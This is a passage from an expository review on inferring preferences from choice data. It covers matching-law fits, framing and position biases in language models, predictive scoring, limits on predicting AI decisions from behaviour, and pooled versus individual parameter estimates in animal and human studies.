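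The preference may come from habit instead of rescaling. A person who repeatedly chose the better poor symbol while learning, and mostly avoided the worse rich one, could go on favouring the first. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tested this explanation with tasks that included variants of one from *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*. One symbol that wins 70% of the time is paired with one that wins 50%, and another 70% symbol is paired with one that wins only 20%. The second 70% symbol is easier to recognize as the better of its pair, so a learner is likely to choose it more often and may go on preferring it when the two 70% symbols are paired.

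Wagner and colleagues analysed new data from 351 people and earlier data from 350. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices outperformed every normalization model they tested. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* also proposes an alternative, in which people reward themselves for reaching a goal, and finds that this model and range adaptation both describe its data adequately. So the choice rates are better established than the reason for them. For someone inferring preferences, the main practical difference is whether to hold constant the range of outcomes in each set or how often the subject has chosen each option.

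When the reference frame changes, the scale for comparing options differs from one pair to the next, whereas in melioration an animal compares the current returns of its options on a common scale.

### An average the subject is still estimating

Experimenters often measure attitudes to risk by offering a subject a choice between a fixed payoff and a variable one with the same average. If the subject consistently chooses the fixed payoff, they call the subject risk-averse. Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Risk evaluation and behaviour*, object that the experimenter knows the averages are equal, having programmed them, but the subject has to estimate them from the payoffs it has seen.

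Their subject estimates probabilities by Bayes' rule. It starts with a beta distribution, whose parameters α and β describe what it expects before the first trial. If a payoff has come up s times in n tries, the subject puts the chance of that payoff at

(α + s)/(α + β + n)

Suppose the fixed option always gives 5, and the variable one gives 8 or 2 with equal probability. The subject starts with α and β both at 1, which treats every probability as equally likely, and tries each option ten times. It has received the 5 every time but still allows for getting nothing, so it puts the chance of the 5 at 11/12 and values the fixed option at 4.58. It values the variable option at 5 if the 8 came up five times, and at 4.5 if the 8 came up four times.

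A subject that cares only about averages would therefore choose the variable option after five 8s in ten payoffs and the fixed option after four. An experimenter might describe the first choice as risk-seeking and the second as risk-averse, although a single payoff made the difference.

Field and Bonsall claim that such a subject will never conclude in finite time that the averages are equal. This is slightly too strong, because bad luck with the variable option can exactly offset the subject's doubt about the fixed one. If the fixed option pays 1.5 and the variable one pays 2 or 1, a subject with the same starting beliefs that has seen the 2 once in five tries values both options at 9/7. Such ties are special cases, so the two options will generally not look equal.

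The argument is purely theoretical, and how much it matters depends on how long the subject has been learning. In the first example, the subject's average payoff from the variable option typically differs from 5 by about 0.95 after ten tries, but by only about 0.1 after a thousand. A longer experiment doesn't help if the subject gives up on the variable option after a bad start, because it never sees the payoffs that would correct its estimate. Its lasting preference for the fixed option would look just like a dislike of risk.

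Psychologists fit the matching law to the reinforcers a subject obtained, not the ones the experimenter programmed, and the same precaution works here. For each choice, the analyst can calculate the average payoff the subject had previously received from each option, and attribute to risk aversion only the behaviour those averages don't explain.

### Banners and recommendations

An online shop can change what people buy by putting a bestseller banner on a product, without changing the product, its price or the alternatives. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, work out what an analyst can learn from such changes. In their model, the range of products is fixed, and a consumer gives product x a utility of u(x) without a banner and u(x) + v(x) with one. The addition v(x) can't be negative, and a banner on one product doesn't change the utility of another.

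This leads to a simple test for a single consumer. Removing the banner from a product she didn't choose should not change her choice, because it can only make that product less attractive. If she buys x when y has a banner, and z when nothing has one, the model can't explain her choices.

With sales figures for a whole population, the test is less obvious. Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example in which 70% of consumers choose product a when nothing has a banner. The share falls to 45% when either b or c has a banner, and to 10% when both do. It looks natural for banners on rival products to draw people away from a, but no population of consumers who follow the model could produce these figures:

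1. A banner on b draws away 25% of consumers, and a banner on c also draws away 25%.
2. A consumer who stays with a in both of those cases prefers it to b with a banner and to c with a banner, so she also stays when both have one.
3. The two banners together can therefore draw away at most 50% of consumers, which leaves at least 20% choosing a.

Cheung and Masatlioglu also present a version in which each product's share is proportional to a weight, as in the logit model. Suppose products a, b and c have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, and a banner on b changes them to 40%, 40% and 20%. The ratio of a to c is still 2:1, as the model requires. The ratio of b to a rose from 1:2 to 1:1, so the banner doubled b's weight. Sales data for every set of up to two banners are enough to determine all the weights, apart from their common scale.

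This model separates the effect of the banner from the appeal of the product, which ordinary sales data can't do. It works only because the analyst knows which products had banners and assumes that a banner never puts anyone off. A shopper who distrusts recommendations would violate that assumption. The model also doesn't show whether u or u + v represents what the consumer really wants.

### Language models and the same gamble in two forms

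Researchers can present a choice to a language model in many forms at little cost, and the form sometimes matters more than the payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles. Some prompts stated the payoffs and probabilities. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble, and the model had to work out the odds. The researchers then fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. In its risk parameter, 1 is neutral, lower values mean risk aversion and higher values mean risk seeking:

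| Who chose | Risk parameter from descriptions | Risk parameter from past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.98 |

GPT-4.1 would seem risk-averse from the first column alone and risk-seeking from the second. GPT-5.1 changed much less. Ge and colleagues found the same division more widely, with models trained for mathematical reasoning being less sensitive to the order of the gambles and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. However, some open-weight reasoning models also changed considerably when shown past payoffs.

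GPT-4.1's figures need particular caution. The fitted model described its choices poorly in both forms. For gains presented as past payoffs, its fitted decisiveness was 0.01, effectively random choice, so the 1.53 must come almost entirely from its choices about losses. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues warn that their data may not determine the parameters uniquely. When they fitted a more standard version of prospect theory to people's choices from descriptions, the risk parameter was 0.04 instead of 0.87.

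Some of the gap between the two forms may come from the samples. In the paper's example, a 70% chance of $100 becomes a history with 15 wins in 20 tries. A model that reads both forms correctly would get an average of $75 from the history and $70 from the description. This is the same problem as Field and Bonsall's. Comparing each choice with the listed payoffs would show how much of the gap comes from this sampling difference.

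The way a model receives its own history can affect its choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two small models choose 100 times between A and B, and after each choice told them what both options had paid. In one task, A paid 6 half the time and B paid 8 on the same occasions, so B was never worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose B 96% of the time when each new prompt listed the whole history, but only 67% of the time when the history was in the earlier messages of a chat. It would be a mistake to infer from this difference that the model cared less about points in the chat.

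A single sentence in the prompt can also make a model less responsive to payoffs. In *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies*, four leading models from January 2026 repeatedly chose which of two opponents to play at rock-paper-scissors. For the first 40 rounds, they had a 70% chance of beating one opponent, and then the two opponents swapped odds. When the prompt said that the first opponent was not very good at the game, all four models adjusted less to the swap. An analyst who didn't know about that sentence might conclude that the models cared little about winning.

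### Small nudges that become persistent choices

Many language models are biased towards the option presented first, as GPT-4o was when it chose between $3,000 and a car. In a series of choices, a model's context can also include its earlier choices, so an early bias can carry over into later ones.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each planet had a 25% chance of gold on every visit, so the models gained nothing by preferring one. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds at each of four randomness settings. The models almost always chose X in the first round. At the least random setting, they made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet in 90–97% of games. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time.

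This pattern doesn't show in the averages. Across its games, Gemini made 61% of its visits to X under that setting, which looks like a mild preference. The other models split their visits more evenly, as did people in an earlier experiment, but people varied much less from game to game. An analyst who pooled a model's games might conclude that it was nearly indifferent, but one who saw only a single game might infer a strong preference for one planet. If a model makes 95 of 100 visits to X, a simple logit fit puts X ahead by 2.9 units of utility, and a fit to the next game could put Y ahead by a similar amount.

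Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model, in which this behaviour came from slow learning and almost no randomness in choice. They had capped the parameter that controls randomness at 5, and most of the estimates were practically at the cap. They interpret this as genuine rigidity, but suggest that a model with a separate tendency to repeat choices might explain the data differently. The letter X always came first, so the experiment can't show whether the models favoured that letter or the first option.

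### Separating the frame from the preference

*Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* explains that experimenters randomize the rewarded side in two-choice tasks so that a subject that always picks one side performs no better than chance. For a language model, the analyst should randomize the order of the options separately from their labels, since otherwise a preference for the letter X looks like a preference for the first position. If the model can see its own past choices, the order also needs to change from round to round within a game. Reversing it only between games would balance positions on average, but each option would still keep the same position throughout a game.

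The analyst should also vary the wording while keeping the payoffs the same, stating them as gains and as losses, and as probabilities and as histories of past outcomes. Each history should contain the payoffs in exactly the stated proportions, so that sampling luck can't explain a difference in choices.

To measure the effect of learning context, the analyst can have half the subjects learn about a 50-point option alongside one worth 14, and the other half learn about it alongside one worth 86. Both groups then choose between the 50-point option and a new option with a stated payoff. If the 50-point option does worse in the second group, the difference must come from the context. The analyst can also add forced choices during learning so that everyone selects the 50-point option equally often. This should eliminate a preference that came only from repetition, but not one that came from rescaling.

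The final test has to include pairs of options the subject never saw during learning, because choices within the original pairs look sensible whether or not the subject has rescaled the options' values. It should give no feedback, or the subject will start to learn the new comparisons during the test.

Randomizing balances the frames but doesn't remove their effects. If a model takes a gamble 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another, the 50% average doesn't describe its behaviour under either. The analyst should estimate the risk parameter separately in each frame and report each estimate with its frame. For GPT-4.1, this would mean reporting 0.79 for described gambles and 1.53 for gambles presented as past payoffs, with the number of gambles and the version of prospect theory for each. Averaging the two to 1.16 would make the model look almost risk-neutral, which it was in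 neither frame.

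## How well fitted models predict new choices

An estimate that comes with its frame can still be wrong within that frame. The usual check is held-out prediction, which means predicting choices that the analyst did not use to fit the model. How hard this is depends on what the model has to predict:

| Target | Example with a pigeon on two keys |
|---|---|
| Session totals | The left key's share of pecks in the sessions used for the fit |
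| The next choice | Whether the next peck goes left or right, given all the earlier ones |
| New conditions of the same task | The left key's share at a food ratio the bird has not yet faced |
| A changed environment | The left key's share after it switches from an interval to a ratio schedule |

The R² values of 0.9 or more that researchers report for the generalized matching law belong to the first row, which isn't held-out prediction. Suppose two pigeons both make 75% of their pecks on the left key when it supplies 75% of the food, and match exactly at every other ratio too. At 75%, the first bird pecks at random with those odds, while the second repeats a pattern of three pecks on the left and one on the right. Each bird's points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1 for both. An observer who knew their rules could predict 75% of the first bird's pecks and all of the second's, but the matching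 line gives the same forecast for both.

A high R² is also weak evidence that a model will predict choices at new payoffs. The subject in an earlier example always made 1.41 times as many responses to the lean option as matching predicts, and the line fitted to its choices had a slope of 0.8 and an R² of 0.98. If the options now pay in the ratio 5:4, the line predicts that 54% of responses will go to the richer option. The subject would actually make 47% of its responses to that option, and so would seem to prefer the one that pays less.

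The fitted line can't predict choices in a changed environment on its own, because it doesn't describe how the schedules turn responses into food. When both keys are on ratio schedules, for example, pigeons usually settle on the one with the smaller ratio. A slope fitted on interval schedules would not have been enough to predict this.

### Recent rewards and recent choices

To predict the next choice, a model has to use the order of events as well as their totals. Trial-by-trial models weight each past reward, usually giving less weight to older ones. A choice rule then converts the weighted sums into a probability.

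The simplest version changes the matching law only slightly. The original law counts every reward in a session equally. Researchers who studied monkeys choosing between two colours for juice let the count leak, so that old rewards gradually drop out of it. If each trial cuts the weight of earlier rewards by a fifth, the recent income from option i is

I_i = r_i(1) + 0.8 r_i(2) + 0.8² r_i(3) + …

Here r_i(k) is the reward that option i gave k trials ago. The probability of choosing option 1 is I_1/(I_1 + I_2). Suppose option 1 gave a reward 10, 11 and 12 trials ago, and option 2 gave one on the last trial. A full count gives option 1 a 75% chance, while the leaky count gives it 25%. A later model described the same monkeys' choices better, partly because its weights fell hyperbolically rather than exponentially.

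Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, also used the animals' own past choices. Two monkeys chose between options on separate trials, under payoff rules similar to Herrnstein's. The relative frequency or size of the rewards changed from block to block without a signal. A model of this kind can take the form

ln(P_L/P_R) = Σ α_k [r_L(k) − r_R(k)] + Σ β_k [c_L(k) − c_R(k)] + γ

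where c_L(k) is 1 if the monkey chose left k trials ago and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant lean to the left. The α weights measure the pull of past rewards, and the β weights measure a tendency to repeat past choices (or to avoid repeating them, if they are negative).

In Lau and Glimcher's experiment, the generalized matching law described the monkeys' total choices of each option well once they had adjusted to a block of trials. The monkeys undermatched the frequency of rewards but matched their size. To capture individual choices and how the monkeys adjusted after each change, Lau and Glimcher had to include both past rewards and past choices in their model. More recent rewards had more influence.

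A model that omits choice weights can overestimate a preference. Suppose a subject leans left by 0.5 in log odds, and its last choice adds 1.5 towards whichever side it chose. It then goes left 88% of the time after a left choice and 27% of the time after a right one, or 69% overall. An analyst who ignored repetition would infer from that 69% a lean of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### What undermatching looks like trial by trial

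*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* traces much of undermatching to how animals respond to single outcomes. The data come from 16 mice that licked left or right and four monkeys that chose between a circle and a square. In both tasks, the better option occasionally became the worse one without warning. For each block of trials, the researchers compared the better option's share of choices with its share of rewards. The gap varied widely between blocks.

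The best single predictor of this gap was how consistently an animal responded after it had chosen the worse option and received nothing. The animal could stay or switch, and the researchers measured the unpredictability of that decision with Shannon entropy. If p is the chance of staying, this is

H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The entropy H of an animal's choices to stay or switch is 1 bit when the two are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits when one of them happens 90% of the time. The study's measure also takes account of how often the animal lost on the worse option. This measure explained about 50% of the variance in deviations from matching in mice and 41% in monkeys. Common measures, such as how often an animal stays after a win, together explained 31% in mice and 34% in monkeys. A regression that used all the common and new measures explained 74% and 57%.

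The measure and the deviation come from the same block of choices, so these correlations are mostly not forecasts. Part of the correlation is probably built in, because an animal that visits the worse option more often will have more losses there and will also tend to undermatch. H is also equally low whether an animal always leaves the worse option after a loss or always stays, although an animal that always stays would undermatch badly.

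The simulations are more informative. The researchers fitted reinforcement-learning models, which update an estimated value for each option after every outcome, and then used them to simulate choices in the same task. Even the best of the plain models produced the wrong distribution of undermatching, and its responses to losses on the worse option were less consistent than the animals'. Adding a memory for past choices cut the largest gap between the simulated and real distributions by over 30% in monkeys, and adding memories for both past choices and losses cut it by over 20% in mice.

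The choice memory typically made the monkeys more likely to leave the better option and stay with the worse one, and had the opposite effect on the mice. The tasks also differed, so the difference may not be due to species.

### One slope from several learning rules

Quite different learning rules can produce matching. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* cites six papers that proposed models of how matching arises, and questions whether the brain chooses at random. A deterministic process could also produce choices that look random to an observer.

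The thesis *Monkey See Computer Do* compared two rhesus monkeys with simulated organisms whose behaviour followed an evolutionary theory of learning. The simulation switched among 33 pairs of schedules without a signal. The generalized matching law fitted the simulated choices well, with parameters comparable to the monkeys', but the simulated organisms adapted faster after each change. An analyst with only the fitted slopes and biases could have mistaken one for the other, but would have seen the difference in the choices just after a change.

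Matching can also come from a process that adjusts a single threshold. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, consider tasks in which an animal has to give response 1 to stimulus 1 and response 2 to stimulus 2. The stimuli might be a low and a high tone that are hard to tell apart. In signal detection theory, each tone produces a noisy value on an internal scale, and the animal gives response 2 whenever this value is above a threshold, called the criterion c.

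In experiments like this, animals tend to follow the generalized matching law for each stimulus separately:

log(B2/B1) = a log(R2/R1) + log b − log d, after stimulus 1

log(B2/B1) = a log(R2/R1) + log b + log d, after stimulus 2

The new term d is larger when the stimuli are easier to tell apart. These equations leave out any difference in the sensitivity a between the stimuli. Suppose response 2 produces three times as many reinforcers as response 1, a is 0.8, b is 1 and d is 4. The equations then predict that the animal will give response 2 on 91% of trials with stimulus 2, and mistakenly on 38% of trials with stimulus 1.

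A criterion in the right place produces exactly these figures. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, and the two stimuli are centred at −ln d and +ln d, then the log odds of response 2 equal the stimulus's centre minus c. Both equations hold when

c = −a ln(R2/R1) − ln b

In the example, c is −0.88, so the animal needs less evidence for the response that pays more.

Earlier models of criterion learning settled on criterion positions inconsistent with these matching laws. Koß and colleagues worked out where the criterion had to be to satisfy the laws, then built a rule that moves it there in response to the outcome of each trial. Their model fitted data from a previous experiment well, and its simulated choices followed the laws.

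A slope of 0.8 can reflect where a threshold settles, or how an animal weights recent rewards. The slope, also called sensitivity, can change with the procedure too. Koß and colleagues describe experiments by McCarthy and Davison in which sensitivity was notably lower when the schedules fixed the reinforcer ratio than when the animals' choices could shift it. A slope from one procedure would therefore predict choices poorly in the other, even though the same law described both.

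### How good is a predictive score?

If a subject chooses left 75% of the time, a model that always predicts left is right 75% of the time, without having learned anything about rewards. Percentages of correct predictions also ignore how confident each prediction was. Many researchers use log loss instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice that occurred. Lower is better. With invented figures for the last two rows, the averages might be:

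| Forecast | Average log loss per choice |
|---|---|
| 50% left on every trial | 0.69 |
| 75% left on every trial | 0.56 |
| A fitted learning model | 0.50 |
| The best possible forecast | 0.48 |

The learning model looks much better than chance, but most of that advantage arises because the subject usually goes left. The model can't improve much further because the remaining variation can't be predicted from the available information.

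Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, who work in economics and computer science, combined these comparisons in a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (baseline loss − model loss)/(baseline loss − best possible loss)

The learning model's completeness is 0.06/0.08, or 75%, when the baseline is the 75% forecast, but it rises to 90% when the baseline is chance, even though the model and the data are the same. A completeness score therefore needs a baseline that a sensible person would have used without the model.

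The best possible loss is usually unknown. With enough data, the analyst can estimate it by grouping trials that followed the same recent history and using the subject's choice frequencies in each group as the predictions. If each trial has two possible choices and two possible outcomes, there are 16 possible histories of two trials but more than a million of ten. Longer histories soon leave too few trials in each group, so analysts often estimate the best possible loss with a flexible machine-learning model. If that model misses a predictable pattern, the estimated loss will be too high, and so will the completeness score.

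The limit on predictive accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a version of prospect theory was about 95% complete at predicting how people value simple lotteries from the prizes and probabilities. Adding response times or a person's earlier answers might allow better forecasts, which would make the same theory less complete. A high score is less impressive if the model could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang later tested models' flexibility by fitting economic models to artificial data, and found that some with only a few parameters were very flexible.

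Measured accuracy also depends on which data are held out. If the analyst holds out single trials scattered through a session, a flexible model can fit the subject's mood that day from the trials on either side. Holding out whole sessions prevents this. Holding out whole subjects instead tests whether the model describes people or animals whose data were not used to fit it.

### Models with few assumptions

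Flexible models can show how much a simpler theory misses. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small recurrent neural networks to individual subjects. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one trial to the next and learns from the data how each choice and reward should change that state. Across six reward-learning tasks, networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than standard cognitive models did. They performed about as well as larger networks.

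These networks are small enough to interpret. With one unit, a researcher can plot how far each outcome moves the internal state from its previous level. In a standard learning model, every reward closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current estimate and the outcome, so the plot is a straight line. A curve would show that the subject learns faster from some starting points than from others. The plot doesn't establish that the internal state is a value, since the network could represent a habit or a threshold in the same way.

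Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in Nature the same year, is a single large model for many people and tasks. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which included about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. On participants left out of the training, Centaur beat specialized cognitive models in almost every experiment. Its log loss was lower by about 0.13 on average, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability about 14% higher than those models did. It also predicted choices well when a familiar task had a new cover story, and when a task offered three options instead of the two in the training tasks.

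Centaur may rely on regularities in how people respond and make little use of what the task is about. Xie and Zhu reported that it could still predict many choices after they removed the task description and left only the record of earlier choices. This is a serious objection to calling Centaur a model of human thought, but a weaker objection to its forecasts, because people do repeat their earlier choices. Lau and Glimcher also needed monkeys' past choices to predict their next ones accurately.

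Namazova and colleagues reported that Centaur predicts well when it receives a person's real choices up to that point, but that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it has to produce a whole series of choices by itself. Small errors can build up because each simulated choice becomes part of the history for the next. The plain reinforcement-learning models failed a similar test when they simulated undermatching.

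Better prediction can improve an estimate of a preference if it reveals something the original model left out, such as the repetition that turned a lean of 0.5 into 0.8. It can't distinguish between preferences that imply the same choices, such as those of the patient agent that paid for a later reward and the short-sighted one that liked paying. Centaur has no parameter for patience, so a researcher who wanted to measure it would have to give Centaur choices between earlier and later payments and fit a discount curve to its answers. All the earlier difficulties with fitting such a curve would then apply to Centaur too.

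### What behaviour in one environment rules out in another

A model that predicts existing choices perfectly can still fail when the environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can conclude about an AI system's decisions in an environment where nobody has seen it act. The paper makes the problem easier by assuming that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and that the system always takes the decision it expects to be best. It also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the original environment.

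What remains unknown is how the system believes the world works. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer has seen the results of both:

| Patients | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% with blood pressure at level 1 | 50% | 100% |
| The 60% with blood pressure at level 0 | 33% | 33% |

Now all the patients take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. Treatment 1 worked better at that level, but it may not be the best choice now, because the 60% who were at level 0 might respond differently from the others. Some unrecorded factor, such as fitness, may affect both a patient's blood pressure and the response to treatment.

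Bellot and colleagues give two sets of causal beliefs that fit all the observed results. Under one, treatment 1 would make 80% of the patients healthy and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the other, the figures would be 40% and 80% respectively. The AI would choose treatment 1 in the first case and treatment 0 in the second, although its past behaviour is the same in both.

The observer can still work out limits on the share of patients each treatment would help. Treatment 1 would help at least the 40% of patients for whom its effect at level 1 is known, and at most all patients. Treatment 0 would help between 20% and 80%. The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 is therefore between −40 and +80 percentage points. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

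A simple condition shows when the past record would be enough. Let q be the share of patients who were already at level 1, and let s1 and s0 be the success rates of the two treatments among them. If the observer has no other information about the patients, treatment 0 can be ruled out only when

s1 − s0 > (1 − q)/q

With success rates of 100% and 50%, q has to be more than two thirds. If q is half or less, no difference in success rates is large enough. The forecast depends on how often the old environment resembled the new one, and more data from the old environment doesn't change that.

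The AI's choices are harder to predict when it gets a vague warning about the change than when it gets an exact description. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure will be different, and not how, its past behaviour rules out no decision. Data on the new patients can help. In their example of an older population, 90% of patients are at level 1. This figure let them show that the expected advantage for treatment 1 is at least −55 points, but that was not enough to predict the choice.

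The limits widen when the assumptions are less exact. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the lower limit in the main example falls from −40 to about −55 points. If the AI pursues a substitute for health that matches actual health at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy, the limit falls to −64. If nothing connects the AI's real goal to the one the observer recorded, any decision is possible. The uncertainty about rewards discussed in the earlier sections adds to the uncertainty about beliefs.

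Some of the AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, for example another sex. Whatever the AI does, its behaviour is compatible with believing that group membership makes no difference and with believing that it makes a large one. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the AI regards its decisions as fair in this sense.

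Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range of possible decisions, especially if those environments already contain part of the change. Suppose the new conditions fix both blood pressure and weight, and only 40% of the original patients had both at the new levels. Then no difference in success rates, however large, could rule out a treatment. But if a trial has already fixed weight at its new level, and 80% of the patients in that trial had the right blood pressure, a difference of more than 25 percentage points between the treatments would rule one out.

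## Whether fitted parameters belong to the individual

A model can predict a group's choices well without accurately describing any individual in it. Researchers who report that animals undermatch or that people dislike risk have usually averaged or pooled data from many subjects, so their estimates may not apply to a given subject. A parameter belongs to an individual only if it describes that individual's own choices and is roughly the same when measured again.

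### One line through several people

Caron (2013), in *On applying the matching law to between-subject data*, discusses a 2005 study in which St Peter and colleagues observed problem behaviour in three people with developmental disabilities. When the researchers pooled all three, the generalized matching law had a slope of 1.04, very close to strict matching. Separate fits gave a different picture:

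| Person | Slope | Bias (log b) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 | 0.16 | 92% |
| Second | 0.76 | 0.33 | 83% |
| Third | 1.11 | 0.07 | 69% |

Two of the three individuals undermatched about as much as animals usually do. The third came closest to the group line but had the worst fit. The three slopes average 0.88, so the group slope isn't even a good summary of the individual slopes.

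A pooled slope can go wrong because it mixes changes within each person with differences between people. Suppose one child has log reinforcer ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and log response ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A second child has the same numbers with minus signs. Each child has a slope of 0.5, but a line through all six points has a slope of 0.93 and explains 97% of the variance. Most of that slope comes from the difference between the children. The first child chooses option 1 more often and gets more reinforcement there, which the schedule could produce even if neither child responded to reinforcement.

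Caron also objects that the three people in the 2005 study had different problem behaviours, so their response ratios measured different things. He compares this to pooling data from a pigeon that chooses between two keys with data from one that chooses between a key and a treadle.

He illustrates the wider problem with six invented subjects whose slopes run from −0.79 to 1.87. Averaging each subject's data into one point gives a group slope of 0.97, which looks like near-perfect matching, and the line explains 89% of the variance. Pooling every point instead gives a slope of 0.66, which looks like clear undermatching, and the line explains 45%.

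Fitting each person's data separately doesn't always solve the problem. Caron describes a 2007 study by Borrero and colleagues of social interaction among undergraduates, in which pooled slopes ran from 0.50 to 1.25 and individual slopes from 0.03 to 1.84. The study had only two reinforcer ratios, and Caron suspects that the students responded so rarely that nearly every response earned a reinforcer. If so, the responses determined the reinforcer ratio, and even the individual slopes were spurious.

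Caron concludes that the generalized matching law should be taken to describe individuals until someone proves otherwise. A line fitted to pooled data may still help someone who only needs to forecast a group's total, such as a shop owner planning stock.

### Rats with four options

Vonder Haar, Frankot and colleagues (2022), in *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making*, had enough animals to show how much individuals can differ. They combined four experiments on brain injury, with 109 rats in total. The rats chose among four holes by poking their noses into one. Each poke produced either sugar pellets or a timeout, during which the rat could earn nothing:

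| Hole | Chance of pellets | Pellets | Timeout otherwise | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 90% | 1 | 5 seconds | 9.81 |
| P2 | 80% | 2 | 10 seconds | 13.71 |
| P3 | 60% | 3 | 30 seconds | 4.50 |
| P4 | 40% | 4 | 40 seconds | 3.31 |

The individual fits covered 80 control and 51 injured rats. Some rats appear in both sets because the researchers used their pre-injury data as control data. For direct comparisons, they used 58 uninjured and 51 injured rats.

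Many control rats had steep slopes, but others were indifferent to the payoffs or preferred the holes that paid less. On average, injured rats had lower slopes and a stronger preference for the risky holes. When Vonder Haar and colleagues fitted the matching law to average values for each population, it explained only 39% of the variance for control rats and 11% for injured rats.

The poor fit isn't surprising. Each poke had a fixed chance of reward, as on a ratio schedule, so a rat would have earned the most by always choosing P2. The rewards for each hole also stayed the same throughout. The slope in this task therefore shows how strongly a rat favours the more rewarding holes, whereas in the usual matching experiment it shows how the rat's choices change when the rewards do.

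The formula in the paper also puts reinforcement on the left and choice on the right, the reverse of the usual equation:

log(R_T/R_O) = a log(B_T/B_O) + log b

T is one hole and O is the other three combined. Reversing a regression changes its slope, because the two slopes multiply to R². If the usual slope is 0.8 and R² is 0.39, the reversed slope is 0.39/0.8, or 0.49. A poor fit or a strong preference therefore lowers the reversed slope. For example, a rat might make 97 of 100 choices at P2 and one at each other hole. If the reinforcement rates are the pellets per minute in the table, its usual slope is about 3.5 and its reversed slope about 0.16, so the rat that chooses best would look almost insensitive to reward.

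Vonder Haar and colleagues expect the best choosers to have the highest slopes, so they may have run the regression the usual way and misprinted the formula. Comparing their slopes with those from other studies would be unwise without checking which regression they ran.

They then sorted the rats by how often they chose each hole, using k-means clustering. This method divides the animals into a chosen number of groups so that each animal is as close as possible to its group's average. Of the five resulting types, one strongly preferred P2, one explored all four holes with a moderate preference for P2, and two took risks, one at P3 and the other at P4. The fifth, a small type made up only of injured rats, preferred P1 and P3. Injured rats were less likely to be in the type that strongly preferred P2.

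The k-means groups suggest that injury moved some rats out of the best-choosing type instead of making every rat slightly less sensitive, which helps explain the lower average slope after injury. But k-means always produces the number of groups the analyst asks for, even when the animals vary continuously. Four groups scored best on a standard statistic, but the researchers chose five because five fitted the group averages better. They advise caution until other data sets show the same types.

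The injury effect was also no larger than the ordinary differences between rats. Injury lowered choice of P2 by 0.79 units, while the standard deviation between rats was 0.98. If the differences follow a bell curve, an injured rat would prefer P2 more than a control rat in about 28% of random pairs. Injury clearly affects choice, but a rat's choices would be a poor way to tell whether it was injured.

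People show a similar pattern in the Iowa Gambling Task, on which the rat task is based. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 50 people choose 200 times among four decks. In the second hundred choices, the group preferred deck C, but only about a third of the individuals did. A quarter preferred D, a tenth liked C and D about equally, and 28% never settled on a stable preference.

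### How little five conditions show

The obvious remedy is to fit each subject separately, but one subject rarely provides enough data. The earlier five-point example, with reinforcer ratios from 1:8 to 8:1, gave a margin of error of 0.24 on the slope. Milder ratios give a much wider margin. Suppose a person completes five conditions with ratios of 1:3, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, and her log response ratios scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of her slope is

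0.1/√Σx² = 0.1/√0.64 = 0.125

where x is the log reinforcer ratio. With five points and two fitted parameters, the 95% margin is 3.18 standard errors, or 0.40. If her estimated slope is 0.8, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.2. She could be barely responsive to the payoffs, match perfectly or overmatch.

Comparing two people is harder still. If both complete these five conditions with the same scatter, their estimated slopes must differ by more than 0.43 before we can be reasonably confident that one person is more sensitive. Running every ratio twice would halve the margin of error on one person's slope to about 0.20, partly because ten points give a much better estimate of the scatter.

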